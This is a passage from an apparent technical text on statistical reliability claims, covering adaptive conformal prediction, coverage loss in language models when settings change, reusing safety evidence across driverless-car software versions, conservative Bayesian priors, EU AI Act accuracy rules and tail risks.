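The bound does not limit the miss rate at any single step. To do that, Gibbs and Candès had to assume that the data follow a particular kind of random process and drift slowly. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore calls the online guarantee weaker than the usual one. By contrast, the learner that Balcan and colleagues describe has a guarantee for individual answers, though not for all of them.

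A program can also meet an average error target with useless sets. One that ignores the payment and returns every answer nine times out of ten, and an empty set the tenth time, meets a 10% error target exactly. *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching* (Bastani, 2021) addresses the same problem with thresholds for ordinary classifiers. A detector that reports a pedestrian in every image satisfies any guarantee about the share of pedestrians found, so Bastani's method looks for the threshold with the fewest false alarms among those that satisfy the guarantee. Anyone who quotes a coverage figure should also give the average set size.

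Errors can cluster when conditions are worst. Suppose ACI, with a 10% target and a step of 0.005, handles 600 easy cases without a miss. Its error level rises from 10% to 40%, so the prediction sets become much smaller. If conditions suddenly worsen, the method can then miss 89 times in a row before the level drops below zero. The miss rate over all 689 cases is 12.9%, well within the bound. For the bank, this could happen if thieves attacked after an ordinary evening.

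The bank could reduce this risk by never letting the level rise above the target. The limit of 21 excess misses would then apply to any stretch of cases, not only those that begin with the first case, because the level would never be more than 10 points above zero. In the example, the longest possible run of misses would be 23. But the bank would give up the lower half of the bound, and its sets would be larger than necessary in quiet periods.

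ACI also needs the correct answer to each case before the next one arrives. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed answers as an open problem, and for fraud the delay can be weeks. A bank handling a million payments a day would process 30 million before it could adjust for a fraud reported a month later. If it counted unreported frauds as hits in the meantime, the level would rise even as misses accumulated. If half the misses are never reported, ACI will hold the recorded miss rate at 0.1% and the true one at about 0.2%. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies methods for cases where only part of this information arrives.

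### Recent improvements

With a fixed step size, ACI keeps adjusting its level even when nothing has changed. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) works out how much of this instability is unavoidable. Over a million cases, even perfect sets with a 10% chance of missing will typically miss √(0.1 × 0.9 × 1,000,000), or 300, more or fewer times than the expected 100,000. A method rarely has to interfere with good sets if it may stray from the target by much more than this variation, but it has to override them repeatedly if the permitted gap is much smaller.

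More precisely, suppose the number of misses must stay within a constant times T^(1−β) of the target. Gui and colleagues count how often a method's set and an ideal set disagree about containing the correct answer when the data are stable. For β up to ½, the best possible method disagrees on the order of √T times, the same as without any long-run requirement. Above ½, the number grows as T^β. Fixed-step ACI corresponds to β = 1, where disagreements grow fastest. Shrinking the steps over time reduces the disagreements, but for every β between 0 and 1 they still grow as T^((1+β)/2), faster than with the best possible method.

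Gui and colleagues' method uses ordinary conformal prediction unless the next result could break one of the limits. If one more miss would break the upper limit, it returns every answer, and if one more hit would break the lower limit, it returns the empty set. In simulations of 250,000 cases, it stayed closer to the ideal sets than ACI did under the same long-run requirement. However, the simulated data were stable, and they leave open how to keep the sets informative under drift. A bank would also probably not want to return an empty set on purpose.

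Other researchers have tried to control the miss rate over shorter periods. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* says that a 2023 method by Bhatnagar and colleagues guarantees coverage over all local intervals. The method limits *regret*, the extra loss compared with the best fixed threshold in hindsight, but Gui and colleagues point out that low regret doesn't by itself imply correct coverage. A buyer worried about the worst hour therefore needs a limit on the misses themselves.

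Users may also want sets at several levels, such as 90% and 99%. If they run ACI separately for each, the 99% set may lack an answer that the 90% set contains. *Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) estimates all the levels together so that each larger set contains the smaller ones. *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) studies a version for drifting data whose memory use and computation per case don't grow as the stream gets longer.

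### A test on language models

Scores can stop being exchangeable even when the questions and the model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on four sets of multiple-choice and classification tasks. They varied the numerical precision of the model's parameters and the *temperature*, which makes the model's probabilities more even or more extreme. Operators often change these settings to save memory or suit a service. Three precisions and four temperatures gave twelve combinations.

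The models ran on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, at the lowest precision and the lowest temperature, with a coverage target of 90%. Average coverage was 90.2% when the threshold came from the same settings, 63.9% when it came from different ones, and 50.8% with the worst choice of settings. The questions, correct answers and training were the same in every case.

Failures were most common at low temperatures, probably because a low temperature pushes the probabilities of all but the top answer towards zero. When the correct answer isn't the top one, its score then exceeds a threshold set at a higher temperature. Low precision made the problem worse but didn't cause all of it. The effect varied between models and datasets, and some mismatched settings gave coverage above the target, so an operator can't apply one standard correction.

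As one remedy, Doula and Mühlhäuser examine calculating a threshold for each of the twelve combinations and always using the highest. This guarantees the target coverage under every combination tested, but makes the sets larger. They tested thresholds that stay fixed during use, not ACI. With a miss rate of 36% and a step of 0.005, ACI's working level would fall from 10% to zero within about 80 questions, but only if somebody supplied the correct answer to each one. An operator without those answers has to recalibrate whenever a setting changes.

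## Carrying evidence over to a new version or a new setting

Developers change some systems, such as driverless cars, too often for any one version to build up a long record. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. The figure comes from applying the rule of three to the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

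By 2020, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had driven more than 20 million miles without human control, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Even if nobody had died in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Strictly speaking, each software update resets the count to zero, because the new version has driven none of those miles. Moving the cars to a new city does the same. Discarding the old miles seems wasteful when most of the software and roads are much as they were, but counting them in full assumes that the change did no harm, which is what the developer has to show.

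### The doubt sets the figure

Suppose the old software makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 miles, an error rate of 10⁻⁵. The developer is 99% sure that the new version is as good. If it isn't, it makes a mistake once in 100 miles. The expected error rate, which is the chance of a mistake on the next mile, is

0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00011.

The developer had five nines and now has just under four. Nearly all of the new expected error rate comes from the 1% doubt. If the old software had been a hundred times better, with one mistake in ten million miles, the new rate would still be about 0.0001. Halving the doubt would nearly halve it.

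Strigini (2025) gave a similar example for airliners in a workshop talk. If 90% of newly certified models have at most one accident in ten million flights, but 10% have one in a hundred flights, a passenger on a new model accepts about a one in a thousand risk of an accident. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini argue that safety assessments should include the chance that the assessment itself is wrong. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, a new version of an aircraft with a long record.

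The 99% also needs evidence, which a developer could get from how earlier updates turned out. The calculation that gave 92% after ten successful projects in ten would give 99% for the next update after 98 harmless ones in a row. A team that updates its software once a month would need about eight years to build that record, and would have to know that none of the 98 updates had made the car worse.

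It is usually quicker to test the new version. A version that makes a mistake every 100 miles is very unlikely to drive 1,000 miles without one, so a clean test of that length almost rules it out. But the developer doesn't know how bad a bad version would be. To be safe, let d be the doubt, y the error rate of a good version and z that of a bad one. After n clean miles, the expected error rate is

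[(1 − d) · y · (1 − y)ⁿ + d · z · (1 − z)ⁿ] / [(1 − d) · (1 − y)ⁿ + d · (1 − z)ⁿ],

and the cautious choice is whatever z makes this highest. The table shows the result for the example, with d = 1% and y = 10⁻⁵.

| Clean miles by the new version | Expected mistakes per million miles, if a bad version errs every 100 miles | The same, for the worst possible z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 47 | 47 |
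| 1,000 | 10 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10.4 |

If a new version hasn't been tested, the worst case is that it errs on every mile. After it drives 1,000 miles without an error, the worst case is that it errs about once every 1,000 miles, because a version that erred much more often would probably have failed the test, and one that erred much less often would do little harm.

The old record therefore greatly reduces the testing needed. Showing an error rate of 10 per million miles from scratch takes 300,000 clean miles, but here 1,000 bring the expected error rate most of the way down to that level. This reduction depends entirely on the 99%, and it applies only to the expected error rate. The 1,000 miles add almost nothing for somebody who wants to be more than 99% sure that the rate is at most 10 per million, since a version with 11 mistakes per million would nearly always complete them without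 a mistake too.

### Taking the worst prior

The last column of the table is an example of *conservative Bayesian inference*. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a *prior*, an initial belief that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone can defend a whole prior. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) observe in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that a single statement is much easier to defend, such as "the failure rate is below one in 1,000 with a probability of at least 80%". The conservative method needs only such statements. It considers every prior consistent with them and reports the worst result.

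Littlewood and colleagues apply this to a system that replaces an older one. The assessor states how sure she is that the old system's failure rate is below some limit, and how sure she is that the new system is no worse than the old. Regulators already rely on the second judgment without putting a number on it. In the United States, a medical device maker can get simplified approval by showing that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to the previous one.

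Suppose she is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, her doubts of 1% and 10% don't overlap and add up to 11%. Before any test, the method has to allow for an 11% chance that the new system fails on every demand, which gives an expected failure rate of 11.1%. Tests of the new system lower this rate quickly, but only to a certain point, as the middle column shows.

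| Clean demands on the new system | Worst-case expected failure rate | The same, with a 50% chance that the old system never fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.036% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.0037% |

The middle column can never fall below 0.1%, even after a billion clean demands. The assessor has said only that the old system fails *at most* once in 1,000 demands and that the new one is *no worse*. A prior in which both systems fail exactly once in 1,000 demands agrees with both statements, so the method does not exclude it. To get a lower figure, she has to say more about how good the old system might be. In the right-hand column, she adds an even chance that the old system has no faults.

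That approach suits a short program that somebody can check line by line. It would be hard to defend for a driverless car or a fraud filter, because nobody expects a learned system to be right on every possible input. The assessor can instead give a full distribution for the old system's failure rate, which also lowers the limit, but then she again has to defend the whole distribution.

Cautious reuse of old evidence can require more testing than ignoring it. With such a distribution and 90% confidence in the improvement, Littlewood and colleagues need 100,000 failure-free demands to claim a failure rate of 0.0114%. A standard test that ignores the old system needs about 40,000 to claim the same rate at 99% confidence. With complete confidence in the improvement, 100,000 demands support a claim of 0.0026%, for which the standard test would need 175,000. The comparison is rough because it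 compares an expected rate with a confidence bound. Still, an assessor with serious doubts about an update may do better to test the new version from scratch.

The same paper warns against using beliefs about the old software as the prior for the new version, even when the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as good. This prior is too optimistic after a test without failures, although it is the worst case before any testing.

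Suppose the old software makes a mistake either once in 1,000 miles or once in 100,000, with equal probability. If the new version has the same two possible rates, then after 3,000 clean miles the expected rate is 58 mistakes per million miles, because the worse version would probably have failed the test. But a new version that is "at least as good" could also make three mistakes in 10,000 miles where the old one made ten. This modest improvement makes the version more likely to pass the test, so a clean result is weaker evidence against it, and the expected rate is 96 per million.

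All of this requires a number for the confidence that the new system is no worse, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had given one. They suggest that 50% should be a safe value for a bug fix, because programmers who fix a bug succeed more often than they make things worse. They suggest that adding a safety check to an unchanged system justifies more confidence, though the check may introduce a fault of its own. Replacing a component with a more reliable one justifies less confidence than it seems to, in their view, because the new component may meet its specification perfectly when the specification is wrong for the system.

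They also point out that the same mathematics applies when the system stays the same and its environment changes. The assessor then needs confidence that the new environment is no harsher than the old one. Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform, which tracks the rocket's motion, in Ariane 5. They wrongly believed that the new rocket was no more demanding.

### A range of priors for language models

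An assessor can keep a range of priors, rather than only the worst one, and report the range of results. This is called *imprecise probability*. Suppose a coin comes up heads three times in ten throws. One prior might be worth one imaginary head and three imaginary tails, and another three heads and one tail. Adding these to the real throws gives estimates of 4/14 and 6/14, so the assessor reports a range of 29% to 43%, which would narrow with more throws.

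Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They define reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks, drawn from a stated mix, without a failure. The method sorts tasks into domains, such as coding, and smaller groups within them, such as basic Python and data science. Results in one group count partly towards the other groups in the same domain, but not towards other domains.

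The prior can also carry over an old record with reduced weight. In the paper's example, an assessor believes that a model gets between 80% and 90% of reasoning tasks right, and gives this belief the weight of 30 to 100 tests. In a simpler statistical model with one group of tasks, if a new version passes 27 of its first 30 tests, the estimate is between 82% and 90%. If it passes 270 of 300, the range narrows to 87.5% to 90%, and the old record has little effect.

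The team tried the method on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, with two sets of coding problems and two of reading questions. On the reading questions, GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the yes-or-no questions correctly but only 55.2% of those from school exams. A user who asks nine yes-or-no questions for every exam question would therefore get about 87% correct answers, and one with the opposite mix about 59%. With Sonnet 4.5, the same two users would get 89% and 85%. GPT-4o's accuracy in one use is thus a poor guide to its accuracy in another, while Sonnet 4.5's carries over fairly well, at least between these two kinds of question.

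Other results in the paper need checking before anyone relies on them. In its table of raw scores, Haiku ranks first on the exam questions and GPT-4o last, but in its account of the estimates, GPT-4o ranks second and Haiku last. In a simulation with a known answer, the method's central estimates lie between 57.8% and 58.0%, but the 90% interval, which must contain them, starts at 58.3%.

The method also assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, so it doesn't cover agents that remember earlier work. The team had no record of real use, so they based the mix of tasks on the sizes of the test sets. An operator would have to supply the real mix and keep it up to date.

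### The same car in another season

For a driverless car, a new season can be a new setting. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that drives in a city through autumn and winter, then continues there in spring and summer. The software and the streets stay the same, but there is less rain, darkness and glare. Each demand on the car is a *scenario*, a short sequence of events in traffic. In the paper's invented example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of the total in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% sure that the car fails no more often in summer than in winter. She is also 80% sure, for each season, that it fails at most once in 10,000 scenarios.

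She wants to know how confident she can be that the system fails at most once per 1,000 summer scenarios. According to the paper, 200 summer scenarios without a failure give a worst-case confidence of 84.4%, and adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to 89.9%. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. More winter driving would add little, because the result then depends on how sure she is that summer is no worse than winter.

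These percentages seem too high for a worst case. The paper leaves out the proof, but anyone can check the result against a particular prior:

| Probability | Failure rate in winter | Failure rate in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | just over 1 in 1,000 | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 0 | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | every scenario | 1 in 10,000 |

This prior is consistent with everything the assessor said. With it, her confidence is 82.7% after the 200 summer scenarios and 84.7% after the winter ones as well, so the winter record adds two percentage points instead of five and a half. If the car had driven 10,000 clean winter scenarios, her confidence would fall to about 76%, because such a long clean record favours the third row, in which the car never fails in winter but does badly in summer.

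Few people would give the third row a probability of 10%, since a car that is perfect in winter rain ought to manage a dry road in June. The method includes that row because the assessor didn't rule it out. Anyone who uses conservative Bayesian inference should look at the prior that produced the answer. If that prior is absurd, the assessor can probably state and defend another belief.

To reuse old miles, the developer needs to know what happened in them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that either lets a car carry on or makes it intervene, for example by braking. The monitor can fail by intervening for no reason or by missing a danger. Salako and Muhammad find that records that show only that a failure occurred can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the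 assessor tries to use them cautiously.

The correct decision is also hard to establish afterwards. If the car brakes and no accident follows, the braking may still have been unnecessary. Somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and may get this wrong. A useful log therefore keeps the monitor's inputs as well as its decisions. Salako and Muhammad also suggest labelling each entry with the software version and the conditions, such as a dry city street by day at 10 to 15 metres per second. A developer who moves to a rainier city can then pick out the miles driven in similar conditions.

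### Expanding in stages

A company can't show that its self-driving cars are as safe as good human drivers until they have driven a very long way, but it wants to know they are safe before then. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) suggests managing the roll-out so that the risk stays acceptable at each stage. The company starts with a few cars and uses each stretch of safe driving as evidence to support a larger one. Many companies already do something like this informally, and the method attaches a number to each step.

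To see why this works, suppose that before the launch there is a 90% chance that the cars are safe enough to have no serious crash in the period that matters. Nobody knows the crash rate in the other 10% of cases, so the calculation uses whichever rate gives the worst result. The table shows the chance that the next stretch of driving will also be free of serious crashes, depending on how long it is compared with the clean record so far.

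| Length of the next stretch | Worst-case chance of no serious crash |
|---|---|
| One tenth of the record | 99.6% |
| As long as the record | 97.4% |
| Ten times the record | 92.7% |

An observer with no useful prior knowledge would put the middle figure at only one half. Before the first mile, the worst-case chance was 90% for even the shortest stretch, because the bad cars might crash at once. The company can therefore keep the risk low by expanding a little at a time.

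The first miles are the most dangerous part of such a plan because no record supports them yet. A company can reduce the harm by starting at low speed or with a safety driver, although miles with a safety driver are weaker evidence about a car without one. The calculation also assumes that the cars and their surroundings stay the same from one stage to the next. If the company updates the software at every stage, or uses each new stage to enter a new city, it has to allow for the uncertainty each change adds.

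### A good average and a school bus

Waymo reports that its cars have considerably fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. This rate is an average over several cities and many software versions. Waymo began its driverless service around Phoenix, where it rarely rains, and later added San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities, and then motorways. The comparison is fair only if the human figure comes from similar roads. Kalra and Paddock, for instance, used 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a national average that includes country roads where few driverless taxis run.

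Even a fair average can be a poor predictor of how a system will perform in a particular situation. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Later that month, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic.

A problem with school buses can disappear in an average. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a car meets a stopped school bus once in 10,000 miles and wrongly passes one in ten of them. If one in 1,000 of these mistakes injures a child, the result is one injury per 100 million miles. In a fleet with one injury per million miles from all causes, this adds 1% to the total, which is too little to notice in crash statistics. But the car handles only 90% of stopped school buses correctly, which is one nine of reliability. Parents would want to know that figure, and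 the company can get it only by counting what its cars do at school buses.

The power cut is different because it affected many cars at once. If 500 cars each stop for ten minutes on the same evening, they may block ambulances, whereas hardly anyone would notice the same stops spread over a year. The average number of stops per mile is the same in both cases. Nobody could have learned much about a blackout from millions of miles driven on ordinary evenings, and the blackout itself counts as little more than one test, as do the 500 attempts with one stolen card.

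A good reply is that a city deciding whether to allow driverless cars is choosing between them and human drivers, so the number of people hurt depends on the overall injury rate. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers would injure 100 people and driverless cars would injure 20, including one at a school bus where a human would have stopped. Keeping the cars off the road because of that one injury would mean 80 more injuries. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and nobody concludes that people should not drive.

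This seems right for the decision about deployment, provided the average comes from the kind of driving the city is deciding about. The company still has reason to address the problem, because it can fix the software, or keep its cars away from schools at certain hours, without giving up the other benefits. The average is less useful for a decision about a different city. If the cars have never driven in snow, their injury rate in Phoenix and Los Angeles is of almost no help in predicting the rate in a Minneapolis winter.

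## Choosing between a probability and another kind of claim

A probability is sometimes the wrong kind of claim to make about reliability. Anyone who does state a reliability figure has to write down what it covers, whether it is meant for a city licensing driverless taxis or for parents near a school bus stop.

### A claim with an expiry date

Nobody can hold a vendor to a claim of "99.9% accurate", because the vendor can blame any bad month on unusual payments. A claim that the bank could enforce needs seven parts, which the table lists with invented values.

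| Part | Wording for the fraud filter |
|---|---|
| Failure event | The filter passes a payment that proves fraudulent within 90 days, or blocks an honest one |
| Operational profile | This bank's retail card payments, in the mix of January to March 2026 |
| Version | Model 4.2 at its standard threshold, with the bank's own blocking rules of 1 January |
| Bound and confidence level | At most one failure per 1,000 payments (95% confidence, one failure in 5,000 random payments); at most 3% of frauds missed (95% confidence, no misses in 100 randomly chosen frauds) |
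| Excluded conditions | Payments from the phone app; days when gift cards exceed 5% of payments |
| Monitoring rule | From July, staff check 1,000 random payments a week, including blocked ones; the bank withdraws the claim if a sequential test with a 1% false-alarm limit raises an alarm |
| Expiry date | 31 December 2026, or earlier if the model, threshold, rules or definition of fraud changes |

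The 95% applies only to payments between January and March. From July to December, the bank relies on the figure by assuming that the later payments are similar, which no test from the spring can confirm. The bank uses the monitoring rule to check this assumption. At 1,000 checks a week, it would typically notice a doubling of the error rate from 0.1% after about 12 weeks. An increase of 50% would take about 43 weeks to detect, so the claim would expire first. A bank that can't accept a 50% increase has to check more payments.

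The expiry date should be based on how quickly earlier versions declined. If the error rate of the fastest-declining version doubled in eight months, an expiry date six months out is defensible, though three or four earlier versions are weak evidence. The claim should also give the share of payments it excludes, because a vendor can make almost any filter look good by excluding difficult payments.

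### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires parts of such a claim for *high-risk* systems, a category that includes credit scoring and many medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must be appropriately accurate throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metric. Under the Act's explanatory notes, providers should give this information without "misunderstandings or misleading statements" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*). Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy, which corresponds to the row of excluded conditions.

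*Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, an engineering guide to Article 15, points out that the Act doesn't clearly define accuracy. A provider can therefore choose between metrics that give very different impressions of the same system. Article 15 also doesn't require a confidence bound or an expiry date. Article 72 partly makes up for this by requiring providers to do post-market monitoring, collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's life under a written plan.

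The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. They would apply to a model that rates the bank's borrowers but not to the bank's fraud filter, because Annex III makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud.

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make to a device, the tests that each changed version must pass, and the risks involved. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release those changes without a new application. The manufacturer has therefore committed in advance to the evidence that each new version needs.

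Such a plan covers changes to the device, but not changes in hospitals or patients. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use and detect when it declines. The request created no new duties.

### The case for keeping the probability

Reliability engineers accept that a probability depends on its conditions, but they use it anyway because they have to compare risks. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil, describes how this works in the oil and gas industry. Assessors estimate how likely each accident is in a year, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and how bad it would be. They then spend money where it reduces risk most. In a well-run American refinery, the highest risk that managers routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000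 chance per year of one death.

Someone who refuses to estimate a probability still has to make the same decisions, but with less information. Suppose a clerk can check a payment at a cost to the bank of £2, a missed fraud costs £400 on average, and the clerk catches every fraud. The check is worth its cost if the chance of fraud is above 2/400, or 0.5%. If the filter's probabilities are wrong by a factor of two, the bank will check too many payments or too few. Without any probabilities, it can't tell which payments are worth checking.

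Expressing risk per year also helps because a reliability figure with many nines can make a serious risk look negligible. If a disaster happens on one payment in a billion, a bank that processes a million payments a day has about a 31% chance of having one within a year.

The refinery's numbers are based on years or decades of records and on detailed models of how equipment fails. Companies developing the most advanced AI have benchmarks instead, and the article says that traditional risk assessment mostly fails for the long-term effects of AI that is smarter than people. It still puts human extinction on the same kind of chart as a refinery fire, using the median answer of 5% to 10% from a 2023 survey of AI experts. For comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the atomic bomb project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million.

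A probability of this sort can guide a decision, and a figure of 5% would be alarming even if it were a thousand times too high. But it summarises opinions, and nobody drew demands from a distribution or counted failures to produce it. It therefore can't have a confidence bound, and monitoring the system's daily errors won't correct it.

A measured rate can also be wrong if it leaves out what the article calls *hidden failures*. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not notice a flat spare until he needs it. Similarly, a bank could count every error its filter makes and still not know that the emergency switch for blocking all payments has stopped working, unless it tests the switch separately.

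### Differences smaller than the drift

Even where accuracy can be measured by counting errors, the last small improvement may not be worth the effort. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argues that small gains in measured accuracy often disappear in use, because developers tune their models on data that differ from the data the models are later used on.

Hand's main example uses 92,258 personal loans from a British bank between 1993 and 1997. He trained a simple linear rule and a more complicated decision tree on 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers, to predict who would fail to repay. The tree did better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. Because the loans ran for two years, the bank would have had to wait until about then to learn how the first 5,000 had turned out, so it could only have started using the tree when its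 advantage was already fading.

Hand's explanation is that a simple rule captures the main differences between good and bad borrowers, which tend to last. A complicated model also captures smaller patterns, which are more likely to change. The definition of a bad borrower can change too. Lenders often count a customer as defaulting after three months of missed payments, but they could choose four if economic conditions changed. A model tuned closely to the old definition may then lose its advantage.

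Hand also compared a linear method with the best published result on ten datasets. The linear method achieved at least 85% of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common class. That statistic makes the linear method look better than it is when error rates are low. On one dataset, its error rate was 8.3% and the best method's was 1.4%, so it made almost six times as many mistakes. Hand credits a colleague with this objection and replies that small differences in error rate may still disappear when the data change.

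The relative difference between two low error rates nearly vanishes if a change adds the same amount to both and that amount is much larger than either rate. It remains if the change multiplies both rates by the same factor. Suppose one filter gets 0.01% of payments wrong and another gets 0.06% wrong. If a new type of fraud adds 0.5 percentage points to both rates, they become 0.51% and 0.56%, and the better filter's advantage hardly matters. If a change in the mix of payments triples both rates, the worse filter still makes six times as many mistakes as the better one.

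Later evidence also limits Hand's argument. The image classifiers in the ImageNet study ranked in nearly the same order on new photographs, and CLIP, which was far more elaborate than the models of 2006, lost less accuracy than an ordinary classifier. His contrast between simple and complicated models seems most convincing when both learn from one narrow set of data. It is useful for a buyer to compare a new product's lead with the usual drift in error rates. If error rates at the bank typically move by 0.05 percentage points in a year, a lead of 0.01 points in one test is a poor reason to change vendors.

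### When the rarest failures do most of the harm

An error rate counts all failures equally. Suppose a payment system makes a £10 mistake once in 1,000 demands and a £1 billion mistake once in ten million. The small mistakes cost an average of 1p per demand, and the large ones an average of £100 per demand. A test on 100,000 demands would find about 100 small mistakes and have a 99% chance of finding no large one. The testers would have measured the error rate quite well but missed nearly all of the expected cost.

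Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, makes a more radical version of this argument in *What's Hard About Long Tails?*. He imagines a fire insurer that earns $2.5 million a month. It pays claims of about $5 million once a year, $25 million once a decade, and in general $N million once every N^1.5 months. He concludes that its expected profit is minus infinity, and would still be if the company prevented the fires that happen once a year and once a decade.

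The conclusion depends on how quickly large claims become rarer. If N^1.5 months is the average wait for a month with claims of at least N million, the expected monthly claims in millions of dollars are

1 + ∫₁^∞ N^(−1.5) dN = 3.

The company then loses about half a million dollars a month, and preventing every month of claims below $25 million would remove 80% of the cost. On this reading of Wentworth's numbers, a claim ten times as large is about 32 times as rare, so the expected loss is finite. It would be infinite only if such a claim were at most ten times as rare. Commenters on the post add that an insurer's policies limit its total liability anyway.

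Wentworth accepts that most losses have a limit, and says the usual difficulty is a vast number of unrelated rare failures. For a car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact in a new way, he counts a trillion places where a problem could arise. The number is about 1.2 billion if order doesn't matter, still far too many to fix one at a time. One commenter objects that a large number of possible failures doesn't make them likely, and that self-driving cars fail in simpler ways, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for one riding it.

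This second argument is about repairing a system, and is less of a problem for measuring one. A random sample of demands gives the combined rate of all rare failures, even if no two of them are alike. It is of little use only when a few failures cause most of the harm. Wentworth gives the example of Knight Capital, a large American trading firm. In August 2012, somebody accidentally connected a component that generated random test orders to the real market. Knight fixed the problem after about 45 minutes, but by then the firm was ruined. Its record of correct trades would have been a poor guide to that risk.

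In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes, who once worked alongside builders of missile guidance systems and spacecraft sensors, explains how engineers make something work the first time. They know exactly what the device must do and in what conditions. They have a model that predicts its behaviour from its parts, and they compare those predictions with many test measurements, so that a discrepancy reveals something they have overlooked. His colleagues built a part of the Parker Solar Probe that worked in the sun's outer atmosphere, where nobody could have tested it beforehand. They had no record of success there, so they relied on their understanding of the device.

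Byrnes thinks such understanding is essential for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could found and run an innovative company by itself. He also thinks nobody has this understanding. Nobody could write down in advance what such a system should do, since its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of. The situations that matter most would also be very different from any safe test. He compares this with a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but might be 10% reliable, or never work at all, at high speed in cold rain.

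A commenter replies that very reliable performance on narrow tasks would still help, just as good brakes help without solving every traffic problem. Byrnes concedes that it is better than nothing. Both can be right, because they disagree mainly about how much of the harm occurs under conditions the reliability figure excludes. Most of a fraud filter's errors will occur on payments much like last month's, so a narrow figure covers most of the harm. For a system that could take irreversible actions in new situations, nearly all the harm may occur under the excluded conditions.

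A milder form of this pessimism is that an AI system that is 99.9% reliable would soon become less reliable without continuing work. The measured declines in performance in hospitals and malware detection make that plausible for many systems. The sensible response is to include the cost of checking and retraining in the price of the system, because a probability that would otherwise go out of date can remain true while somebody maintains the system.

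### Proving a rule instead of counting failures

A worst-case proof covers every demand that meets its assumptions, so the frequency of each demand doesn't matter. Suppose a few lines of ordinary code hold every payment above £10,000 until a clerk approves it. The bank can prove that no such payment goes through without approval, whatever thieves try and however the mix of payments changes. It can't prove in the same way that the filter never passes a fraud, because the payment data includes the amount but not whether a thief or the customer typed in the card number.

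Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to prove claims about effects in the world as well. Their approach needs three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

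The guarantee doesn't have to promise zero failures. It can also be a proven upper limit on the probability of failure.

They argue against relying on tests because testers can always miss something that an opponent later finds. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They also point to civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theoretical understanding later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

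The world model can describe a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting exactly what people will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for each of them. For example, a proof about a driverless car could cover every direction in which a pedestrian might step. This makes the system more cautious, because a car that must be safe whatever any pedestrian does has to drive very slowly whenever people are near the road, such as at a bus stop.

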